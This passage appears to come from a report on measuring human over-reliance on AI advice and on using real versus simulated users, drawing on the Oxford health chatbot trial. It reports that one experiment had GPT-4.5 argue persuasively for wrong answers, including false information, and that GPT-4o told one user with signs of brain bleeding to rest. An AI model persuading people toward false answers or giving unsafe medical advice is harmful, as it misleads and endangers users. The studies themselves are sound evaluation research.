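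Suppose also that the nurses were initially wrong in 50 of the 160 cases where the AI was right, and switched in 40 of those 50. Their relative AI reliance is 80%. Without advice, they would have been right in 135 of the 200 cases, or 67.5%, so the system helped them a great deal.

Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for cases where someone gives up a right answer to follow wrong advice. By that definition, the nurses over-relied in 9 of 25 cases (36%), compared with 24 of 40 (60%) under the broader definition. The broader rate is more useful for measuring how many AI errors reach callers, and the narrower one for measuring how many errors the AI caused. A standard that limits over-reliance would have to specify which rate it meant.

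Asking participants to answer before they see the advice may also change the result. People often consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and someone who has already given one may find it easier to resist bad advice. If so, these experiments understate over-reliance in ordinary use. An evaluator could test this by showing a second group the advice immediately.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moves towards the advice:

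Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a homeowner expects a repair to cost £200, a chatbot says £300 and the homeowner settles on £270, the weight of advice is 70 ÷ 100, or 0.7. It would be 0 if the homeowner ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it fully. But if the repair really costs £220, the advice has increased the homeowner's error from £20 to £50. An evaluator therefore also needs the true figure to tell whether the homeowner relied too much on the advice. The measure cannot be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice.

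### Rel-A.I. and reliance drills

Researchers proposed two different methods in 2024. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia game to study how an AI system's wording affects reliance. Players saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and only the beginning of the AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". They could rely on the hidden answer or say they would look it up later. Relying on the AI gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored nothing.

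Three experiments, each with 50 people, showed that how much people rely on the same phrase can depend on its context. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase when it came from a system that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. They also relied about 10% more on answers to questions involving calculation. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7% on average.

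Before release, a provider could use this game to compare ways of expressing doubt. But the players had no answer to examine, so the game cannot measure whether people notice a wrong one. The players' points also did not affect their pay, which may have made them more willing to gamble.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing people during their actual work. An organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI output its staff use and records who catches them, much as companies test employees with fake scam emails. In one example, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients. The drill adds a medical error to a draft, and a doctor who corrects it passes. An employer could use such a drill to test for the automation bias that overseers are only expected to remain aware of under Article 14 of the AI Act.

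A doctor could send the altered email, so Hunter and colleagues recommend a risk assessment, checks for harm after each drill, and, where mistakes would be too dangerous, a separate training environment. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious or teach them to reject good advice.

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A drill is not enough to establish over-reliance, because a medical student who misses a planted error in a diagnosis may be over-relying on the AI or may not know the subject. To tell which, the organisation would also have to test the student on similar cases without AI.

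### Do people learn when to distrust an AI?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on whether people stop following an AI system that keeps getting things wrong. The third, with 420 students, provides the clearest measure of over-reliance.

Each student answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received AI advice on five of them. For some students the AI was right on all of the first four, and for the others it was wrong on all four. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each of these. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always gave the wrong answer. Some students discussed the questions with the AI, and others saw only a one-line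 hint.

Discussion led 42% of students to abandon their right answer, compared with 17% for hints. The table shows how the results depended on the AI's earlier record and on whether students received feedback.

| Share who switched to the wrong answer | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
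| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, students whose AI had always been wrong learned to resist it, but two-thirds of those whose AI had always been right gave up an answer they had been almost sure of. This matters for very accurate systems, whose users will usually have seen many good answers before a bad one.

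These percentages are probably higher than they would be if an ordinary chatbot made a mistake. Jones and colleagues told the model, OpenAI's now-withdrawn GPT-4.5, to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to give false information. On the other hand, the students knew their adviser might be wrong. Comparing discussion with hints is more informative than either figure alone, because it suggests that a test with one-line recommendations could seriously underestimate over-reliance on a chatbot.

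### Trust questionnaires

Asking people how much they trust a system, as NIST did in its ARIA pilot, would be cheaper than observing their behaviour but may be a poor measure of reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which means their own reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

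Trust and behaviour can differ for good reasons. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank's adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also reject a particular recommendation.

In other cases, people seem to notice a problem without acting on it. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, 128 students discussed questions with an AI but received no feedback. Students whose AI had been consistently wrong rated it as wrong more often than those whose AI had been right (an average of 4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet when the AI disagreed with them on the last question, 89% of the first group and 90% of the second adopted its answer.

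Questionnaires and behaviour agreed better in the first experiment, in which students did receive feedback. They rated the consistently wrong AI as less reliable and followed it less often (61% of cases, compared with 95% for the consistently right one). Ordinary users often have no such feedback, so a low trust rating does not show that they will reject bad advice. Questionnaires can help explain why people relied on a system, but measuring reliance still requires counting how often they followed its advice.

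### Explanations and sources

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes, as many designers hoped they would. One reason is that a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual and mathematical questions with answers from a fictional AI model called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers. They also increased reliance on right answers, but by less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

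Sources may work better because users can check them independently, whereas an explanation comes from the same system as the answer. That advantage depends on the sources being real and relevant, and on users opening them.

Mishra and colleagues tested explanations with 240 people judging used-car prices. The AI combined an assessment based on the car's photographs with one based on its specifications, and was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the combined recommendation. Others also saw the separate assessments, a written explanation or both.

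People with the fullest display followed 77% of the AI's correct recommendations, compared with 68% for people with the plainest. But they overrode only 35% of its wrong ones, compared with 44%. The extra information reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance by nine percentage points each. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, people still made better decisions overall. A provider could truthfully advertise that improvement without mentioning that users caught fewer of the AI's errors.

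Participants were also more likely to follow the AI when they saw that its two assessments agreed. Agreement was no evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had selected the cases so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed.

Explanations do not always have this drawback. When Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words behind the AI's judgement raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance (72% without highlighting, 69% with it) and trust ratings hardly changed. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that self-reliance was lower with explanations that included examples than with no explanation. Providers should therefore test the explanations they plan to use.

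### Uncertainty wording and prompts to think

A chatbot can also warn users that it may be wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", reduced reliance on a chatbot's answers. But Raees and Papangelis report that showing an AI system's uncertainty was one of the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

These findings are compatible, because a warning on every answer could make people reject good and bad advice equally. A warning improves decisions only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. So besides testing the wording, evaluators need to show people the model's own answers and warnings together, and measure how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

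Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI system produced a plan and a draft, and participants judged whether the work was ready to use. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

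Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But participants considered the "what if" exercise more helpful, so a company that chose between the two based on a customer survey would probably have picked the less effective one.

Such prompts can also lead people to reject too much correct advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. If the nurses in the worked example had caught ten more of the AI's errors but rejected 20 more of its right answers, their over-reliance would have fallen from 60% to 35%, but their accuracy would also have fallen, from 83% to 78%.

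### Unrealistic error rates

Experimenters often include far more errors than people would meet in real use. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that it was right only half the time. In *Is That Clear?*, two of the three AI responses each participant saw contained an error.

If half of the advice is wrong, evaluators can observe 40 errors in 80 decisions instead of 4,000. They can then calculate team accuracy from the two rates and the system's real accuracy. The estimate is valid only if people behave the same way when errors are rare.

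In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback became much more sceptical of an AI that was often wrong. A test with many errors could therefore underestimate over-reliance on a usually reliable system. One remedy is to test separate groups at different error rates, such as 50%, 20% and 5%. If over-reliance rises as errors become rarer, the evaluator should not assume that the figure from the 50% group applies to a system that is 99% accurate.

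The errors should also be ones that the system really makes, because planted errors might be much easier or harder to notice. Evaluators can collect natural errors without participants by running the system on thousands of questions with known answers, and then show people a selection.

### Reliance that makes sense

Accepting a wrong answer is not always a mistake in judgement. Checking takes time, and it is worthwhile only if:

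chance of an error × chance that checking catches it × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, and a check costs £1 of the user's time and always finds the error. If a bad film recommendation wastes £5, checking saves 5p on average, which is less than it costs. If a wrong medicine dose would cause £10,000 of harm, checking saves £100 on average. Someone who never checks film recommendations accepts every wrong one, so their over-reliance rate is 100%, but they are behaving sensibly.

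Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people over-rely on AI less when they care about avoiding a mistake, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are classifying the mood of a tweet. Experiments with trivial tasks may therefore overstate how much people over-rely on AI in serious decisions.

If an AI system's errors follow no pattern that people can detect, scrutinizing its advice will not help. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the best policy is then to accept all the advice if the AI is better than the person on average, and none of it if the AI is worse. A high over-reliance rate in that situation is a reason to improve the system or add an independent check rather than tell users to be more careful.

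This defence of reliance has limits. Users often do not know how likely an error is, so they cannot make the calculation. The person who saves time may also not be the one harmed by an error. A nurse who accepts every recommendation can answer more calls, but the callers bear the risk of a wrong one.

### Questions without an agreed answer

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. For example, an evaluator cannot score a chatbot's reply as right or wrong when someone asks it whether to leave their job.

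Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest judging reliance by its results, so that a person over-relies if they rely on the AI and do not achieve the outcome they wanted. For example, if someone changed jobs on an AI's advice, an evaluator might ask them several months later whether they are happier.

But good advice can turn out badly. If the new employer went bankrupt for reasons nobody could have predicted, the same definition would count reasonable reliance as over-reliance. Comparing people who used the chatbot with a group who didn't have it would show whether users did better or worse on average, but not which of them had relied on it too much.

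Evaluators could instead measure influence directly by having a chatbot give each person a reasonable argument for one of two opposite choices in an imaginary dilemma, assigned at random. They could then compare the two groups' decisions. A large difference would show that the advice strongly affected decisions, but not that anyone was wrong to follow it.

Even for factual questions, saying "I don't know" can be better than accepting or rejecting an AI's answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six film questions that were hard for people and likely to make the AI invent an answer. Access to the AI made participants less willing to admit that they did not know, even when its advice was wrong. A health evaluation should allow "I don't know" as a response, because a user who remains unsure and calls a doctor may have made the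 best choice.

### Long answers accepted in part

People often keep some of an AI system's output and change the rest. Suppose a chatbot writes a ten-item packing list for a hiking trip, and the user keeps one of the two bad suggestions and rejects two of the eight good ones. Scoring each item separately gives an over-reliance rate of 50% and an under-reliance rate of 25%, whereas a single score for the whole list would hide both.

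This requires someone to divide the output into parts and judge each one, which is harder for an essay than for a list. The parts also differ in importance, since forgetting water could be more dangerous than forgetting spare socks.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several measures that can be automated, including edit distance, which counts the changes between the AI's draft and the final version. This shows how much text a person kept but not whether they kept the errors. A doctor editing an AI-drafted email could correct a dangerous dose by changing one digit, or rewrite every sentence and leave the dose alone. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance unless evaluators also track whether known errors remain.

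Conversations add another difficulty, because there may be no single moment when the user accepts the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose following a person's reliance from turn to turn and recording whether they check other sources. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports that some of the people who relied most heavily on a chatbot suspected it was wrong, but questioned it further instead of checking other sources. One participant said they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". An evaluator who counted follow-up questions as a sign of healthy scepticism would have misread that conversation.

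## Must tests use real people, or will simulated users do?

A test needs real people if it is meant to show what users will understand, decide or gain. Simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person, are useful for finding faults quickly and comparing versions of a system. But they tend to be more cooperative than real users, so tests that rely on them can give badly wrong results. In a University of Oxford study of three health chatbots, simulated patients identified their conditions far more often than real people did with the same chatbots.

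### The Oxford trial

This was the health experiment by Bean and colleagues described earlier. They randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to the control group, whose members used their usual sources. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), and a team of doctors agreed on the right answers.

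The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports each model's score.

| Model tested alone | Named a relevant condition | Recommended the right care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 56.3% |

Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions but the worst at recommending care, so a provider that tested only diagnosis would have picked the wrong model for deciding who should go to hospital.

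People using the models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% in the control group. They chose the right care in at most 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reported that the control group was 76% more likely to identify a relevant condition, but 47.0 is only about 36% more than 34.5. The 76% probably compares odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which make the difference look larger when right answers are this common.

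Useful information went missing at two points. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people, who often left out important details. People then included a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers. A chatbot that asked better questions might prevent the first drop, of about 29 percentage points, without affecting the second, of at least 31.

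Wording mattered too. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding on the brain. GPT-4o told the one who wrote of "suddenly" developing the worst headache ever to get immediate medical help. It told the other, who called the headache "terrible", to rest in a dark room. "Suddenly" may have mattered more than "terrible", because sudden onset is a warning sign, but the researchers do not know why the advice differed.

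Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They told a separate language model to play someone assessing their own symptoms, put medical terms into everyday language and keep its messages fairly short. They also told it not to use medical knowledge or make up symptoms. According to VentureBeat, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. That was closer to the human result than the models' 94.9%, but still at least 26 percentage points too high.

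An error of that size would have reversed the trial's conclusion. A provider that compared the simulated patients' 60.7% with the control group's 47.0% would have reported that chatbots improved diagnosis by almost 14 points, when the real people who used them did at least 12 points worse than the control group.

The simulated patient's instructions explain part of the gap. They called for simple words but included nothing about forgetting a symptom, skimming a reply or giving up after one message. The ban on medical knowledge was probably also hard to follow, since a model that has learned why a stiff neck matters is unlikely to leave it out by accident.

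Even the trial with people only approximated real illness. The Decoder points out that participants acted out a script and used the models through a programming interface instead of a consumer product such as ChatGPT, which comes with its own instructions to the model. Someone with a real headache would know more about their symptoms than a script could tell them, but might be in too much pain to type them out.

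### Tests of newer models

Newer models than the three in the trial may be better at asking for missing details. That could help a great deal, because doctors learn much of what they need by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new patients and took their medical histories. In 66 cases, the diagnosis at that point matched the final diagnosis.

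The same paper tests models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short added instruction. It examines whether they ask key questions first, correct a patient's unsafe plan, and leave notes that a clinician could use. These checks are sensible, but they cover only the model's behavior, and a chatbot could ask every key question and still write a reply that patients misread.

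Two other studies of newer systems have a similar limitation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines the product's advice on how urgently to seek care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates an emergency triage tool, and uses GPT-5.2 for one version of the tool, the simulated patient and the AI judge. Human raters used the same scorecard as the judge, which provides some check on the judge but none on the simulated patient. If GPT-5.2 did not recognise an unusual description of a heart attack, the simulated patient might never use that description, and neither the tool's answers nor the judge's scores would reveal the problem.

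None of these studies repeats the Oxford trial, because none measures what members of the public decide. The Oxford team told Reuters that it plans a similar study in other countries and languages. Until someone publishes a trial with current models, a provider can reasonably say that its chatbot asks better questions than GPT-4o did, but not that patients make better decisions as a result.

### How a human uplift study works

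The Oxford trial is an example of a human uplift study. For the public health chatbot specified earlier, such a study would have five steps:

1. Choose the baseline. The control group might use search engines and health websites, phone a nurse or have no help at all.
2. Assign people to the chatbot or the baseline at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in age, education, medical knowledge and everything else.
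3. Give both groups the same task, such as watching a video of a feverish child and deciding what to do.
4. Measure the outcome against an answer that doctors agreed on beforehand.
5. Compare the groups, keeping everyone in the group to which they were assigned, even people who ignored the chatbot.

The fifth step keeps people who never opened the chatbot in the analysis, even though they cannot have benefited from it. They may differ from those who used it, perhaps by being more confident or more ill, so removing them would undo the randomisation. Keeping them also shows what happens when a health service offers the chatbot to everyone, which is what the service most needs to know.

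The number of participants depends mainly on how small an effect the study needs to detect. If *p* is the success rate without the chatbot and *q* is the rate with it, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

People per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

If 47% of people choose the right care without the chatbot and 57% would do so with it, the study needs about 390 people in each group to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 47% to 52% takes about 1,570 people per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. Both figures assume one decision per person. Ten decisions each from 39 people would provide much less information than one each from 390.

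### Four practical difficulties

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run these studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. The practitioners reported difficulties including fast-changing models, shifting baselines, participants with uneven AI skills, and real-world settings where researchers cannot fully control who uses AI.

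Model changes cause problems both during a study and after it. Researchers can fix the version for the length of the study, but the provider may have withdrawn it by the time they publish. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes the trial's senior author, Adam Mahdi, comparing tests of AI with clinical trials of medicines. The comparison is a fair argument for using real people, but a chatbot may behave differently within weeks of its trial, whereas a drug remains the same molecule.

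Paskov and colleagues document some solutions, including standardised task libraries and infrastructure for tracking versions. A shared library would not stop results from ageing, but researchers could repeat tests faster because they would not have to write and check new scenarios.

People's usual methods change too, which shifts the baseline. Most of the Oxford control group used a search engine in 2024. Many searches now return an AI-written summary above the links, so a control group told to do whatever it normally does would get help from AI without looking for it. That would spoil a study of the effect of AI itself, which needs a control group that uses no AI. It would not spoil a study for a health service deciding whether to launch a chatbot, because the service wants to know if the chatbot improves on what people already do, including reading AI summaries.

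An average result can be misleading when users differ in their skill with AI. Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate of experienced users by 15 points and lowers that of inexperienced users by 5. A study with equal numbers of each would find an average gain of 5 points. But if 80% of the chatbot's eventual users were inexperienced, it would lower the overall success rate by 1 point. Randomisation cannot prevent this, since it makes the treatment and control groups similar to each other but not to the public. Researchers have to measure AI skill beforehand and report the results separately for each skill level.

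If people in the control group use AI anyway, the AI's effect looks smaller. For example, if a chatbot raises success by 10 points and 30% of the control group secretly uses it, the measured difference will be about 7 points. The researchers could need about twice as many participants to detect it. If they know how many people in each group used the chatbot, they can divide the 7 points by the difference in use (100% minus 30%) to recover the 10. This works only if everyone who used the chatbot benefited similarly and reported their use honestly. People who broke the rules may not report it honestly.

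This kind of contamination also makes a harmful chatbot look safer. A provider with no interest in finding harm therefore has little reason to prevent contamination in its control group, and a regulator should ask what the provider did to prevent it.

### Emerging rules for uplift studies

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for these studies. Each consists of a requirement, the reason for it, instructions for carrying it out and the supporting evidence. The guidelines are based on five principles, four of them from a framework social scientists have used for decades. The table applies the principles to the health chatbot.

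| Principle | Question it asks | How a health-chatbot study could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure the ability of interest? | It counts how many illnesses people can name, not whether they seek the right care |
| Internal validity | Did access to the AI cause the difference? | People in the control group use a chatbot on their phones |
| External validity | To which people, tasks and settings does the result apply? | It recruits fluent English speakers and makes claims about all patients |
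| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the numerical evidence strong enough? | It tests 40 people and treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check and repeat the study? | It does not say which version of the model people used |

The fifth principle has four levels. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and materials, then have someone independent verify them. At the fourth level, others test whether the finding holds when they rerun the analysis, analyse the same data differently or collect new data. Kelly and colleagues argue that the strength of a causal claim should depend on how far others can verify it. On that view, a provider that publishes only a percentage in a press release could make only a very weak causal claim.

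Their most demanding rule may be the statistical significance threshold for new causal claims, which they set at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, chance alone would produce a result this strong only once in 200 studies. The health study would then need about 660 people per group, instead of 390, to detect the rise from 47% to 57%.

That strictness makes sense for a company that wants to advertise a benefit, but less for a regulator looking for harm. Suppose a study with 390 people per group finds that 39% of chatbot users choose the right care, compared with 47% of the control group. The result would pass the usual significance threshold but not the stricter one of 0.005. Yet the plausible range runs from about 1 to 15 points worse than the control group, and it would be reckless to release the chatbot because the evidence missed the stricter threshold. Kelly and colleagues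 reduce this problem by also asking researchers to report the size of an effect and its range, instead of relying on whether the result is significant. A standard that adopted their threshold should state that providers cannot use it to dismiss signs of harm.

Older rules address some of the same issues. CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI, adds 14 items, such as the algorithm's version and how people interacted with it, to a general checklist. SPIRIT-AI does the same for trial plans. Both suit a hospital product better than a general chatbot because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, they assume a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same. STREAM, a reporting framework for tests of chemical and biological threats, does not cover randomised trials with people.

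The US government has also begun to write guidance, publishing an initial draft of SP 2400-801 on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft and requested comments by 22 February 2027. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) The draft's title presents it as a step towards best practices, while Kelly and colleagues word their guidelines as requirements. Neither document binds a provider, but a regulator or standards committee could adopt parts of either.

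People in the field disagree about what "uplift" means. Kelly and colleagues note that the word implies an improvement, whereas a trial can find no effect or a negative one, as the Oxford trial did. They prefer "AI evaluation RCT" (randomised controlled trial). They also note that the UK's AI Safety Institute described uplift studies as assessing how bad actors might use AI to cause harm, while researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, include any increase in human performance. A provider could therefore report extensive uplift testing after studying only would-be attackers. The broader meaning is the relevant one for foreseeable use.

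### How to build a simulated user

To build a simulated user, an evaluator instructs a language model to play a person with a particular background, goal and way of writing. A program passes messages between this model and the system under test until the simulated user reaches a decision or runs out of turns. A person, another model or an automatic rule then scores the conversation.

To simulate the tired parent in the health specification, the evaluator might tell the model that it is 3 a.m., the child is two years old and the thermometer reads 39.5°C. It is harder to specify which of their observations the parent would volunteer. The instructions could say that the skin below the child's ribs pulls in with each breath, but that the parent mentions this only if the chatbot asks about it in plain words. Without that condition, the model will probably mention both the fever and the breathing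 in its first message.

The evaluator still has to estimate how many parents would mention the breathing unprompted. If the estimate is 10% and the true figure is 60%, the test will exaggerate the danger, and the opposite error would understate it. The best source for that number is conversations with real parents, so a good simulation usually depends on an earlier human study.

Evaluators can validate a simulated user by comparing its messages, decisions or ratings with those of real people, or by checking whether it ranks several chatbots in the same order as they do. A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, one that raised every chatbot's score by 26 points would rank them perfectly but be useless for judging whether any of them was safe.

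*SimulatorArena* (2025) checks both messages and ratings. It contains 909 conversations in which real people worked with a language model on mathematics tutoring or document writing. The best simulators used profiles of a user's background and writing style, and their ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements on both tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. At 0.7, simulated ratings are good enough to pick out clearly weak assistants, but could easily put two similar ones in the wrong order. Rank correlation also does not detect the kind of constant error just described.

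Evaluators can sometimes validate a particular use of a simulation rather than the simulated user as a whole. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues did this in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests for 14 behaviours that make chatbots seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings. They had simulated users talk with the chatbots over several turns, and found that most of the behaviours first appeared only after more than one turn. They then ran a study with 1,101 people and found that these behaviours predicted how human-like real users thought a chatbot was. This supports using the automated count to measure how human-like a chatbot seems, but it does not show that the same simulated users would predict whether people grow attached to a chatbot or take its advice.

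### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users are common in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing an order, because testers can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. *AI medical chatbots*, a *BMJ* column (Salisbury, 2026), describes simulated patients as a common way to test medical chatbots too. Researchers have now directly compared simulated users with real people, mostly in customer service, coding and writing.

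The largest of these comparisons used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a company's rules. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users attempted the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users behaved differently from the people in ways that can change how often the agent succeeds, so a good result with a simulated user shows only that the agent can handle that simulated user.

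The simulated users were more cooperative than real ones. They gave more information at the start, behaved more alike and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. People who want a refund often leave out the order number, and some argue when they are refused. Testing an agent only on patient customers who have their order numbers ready misses the situations in which it is most likely to fail.

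Many of the simulated users also rated the conversations higher than people did. The benchmark's automatic pass-or-fail score missed some things that mattered, such as the quality of the interaction. A conversation would pass even if the customer had to repeat the same details four times to get the refund.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a subset of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. A provider could therefore raise its published score without changing the product. Anyone comparing two products has to use the same simulated users for both, and should report which model played them.

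They also found that simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Such errors can cancel out in an average. If an agent succeeds with real customers in 70% of moderate tasks and 30% of hard ones, a simulation that gives 80% and 20% will still produce the right average for an equal mix, 50%. A provider that checked only the average would think its simulation was accurate and spend its time on the wrong problems.

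Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. This matters for the health specification, which includes a user with limited English. These results suggest that providers should reserve their human participants for the groups that models imitate badly, even though such people may be hard to recruit and simulating them may be tempting.

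The variety of real users' behaviour is also hard to simulate. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulated users with real people on coding and writing tasks, using the whole range of behaviour instead of the average, and finds a large gap. The simulators reproduced some real behaviours, missed others and produced some that real users did not show. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap, which suggests that a provider should not rely on a single one. However, combining simulators cannot help with a behaviour that every available one misses.

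This evidence mostly concerns retail, coding and writing, where mistakes do little harm, but it agrees with the Oxford result in health. One plausible reason for the pattern is that developers train chatbots to be clear, polite and helpful, which makes them poorly suited to playing a confused or irritated customer.

Human studies are also artificial. When an online volunteer is paid £2.25 to pretend to have a headache, the study can miss the effects of fear, pain and exhaustion. But the volunteer still reads, types, forgets and misunderstands as a person does, and the Oxford trial shows how much those failings matter. Better simulators, trained on real conversations, may eventually reproduce them. A provider that claims its simulator does so should show that it predicted the result of a human study that was not used to develop it.

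### Which questions each method can answer

The right method depends on the claim a provider wants to support. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a simple online task like the one in the Oxford trial.

| Question about the health chatbot | Method | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ever give the wrong emergency number? | Fixed prompts | Minutes or hours; cheap enough to repeat after every change |
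| Does it ask about breathing if a parent does not mention it? | Simulated users | Hours; cheap, but somebody has to read a sample of the conversations |
| Which of two versions copes better with vague messages? | Simulated users, then people if the result is close | Hours for the simulation; days or weeks for people |
| Do people understand the reply and choose the right care? | Real people using the chatbot | Weeks; perhaps a few thousand pounds in payments, plus staff |
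| Do people choose better with the chatbot than without it? | Randomised trial with a control group | Weeks or months; at least twice as many people |

Simulated users cannot answer the last question, even in principle, because they cannot provide the baseline. Patients in the control group must decide what care to seek without a language model's help, but a simulated patient is itself a language model. Its score would reflect the model's medical knowledge, not what a member of the public would do with a search engine.

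In other cases, simulation is the only acceptable choice. A provider cannot ethically recruit people in a suicidal crisis to find out whether an untested chatbot makes them worse, but it can have a simulated user express suicidal thoughts in hundreds of ways and check every reply. Once the chatbot has passed, clinicians can try it, and people who have recovered from a crisis can judge whether its replies would have helped. None of these tests measures the effect on someone at risk, so a provider should not claim that they do.

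Paying two groups of 390 participants at the Oxford rate would cost only about £1,800, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. A provider that updates its chatbot every fortnight could run a trial with real people for each major release and use simulated users in between.

### Calibrating simulations with people

Evaluators can combine the two methods by having people repeat a random sample of the simulated tests, then correcting the simulated result:

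Corrected rate = simulated rate in all tests + (human rate − simulated rate in the shared tests)

Suppose simulated patients try 1,000 scenarios and choose the right care in 60%. Real people try 100 of these, picked at random, and choose correctly in 35%, while the simulated patients choose correctly in 61% of the same 100. The corrected estimate for real people across all 1,000 scenarios is 60% + (35% − 61%) = 34%.

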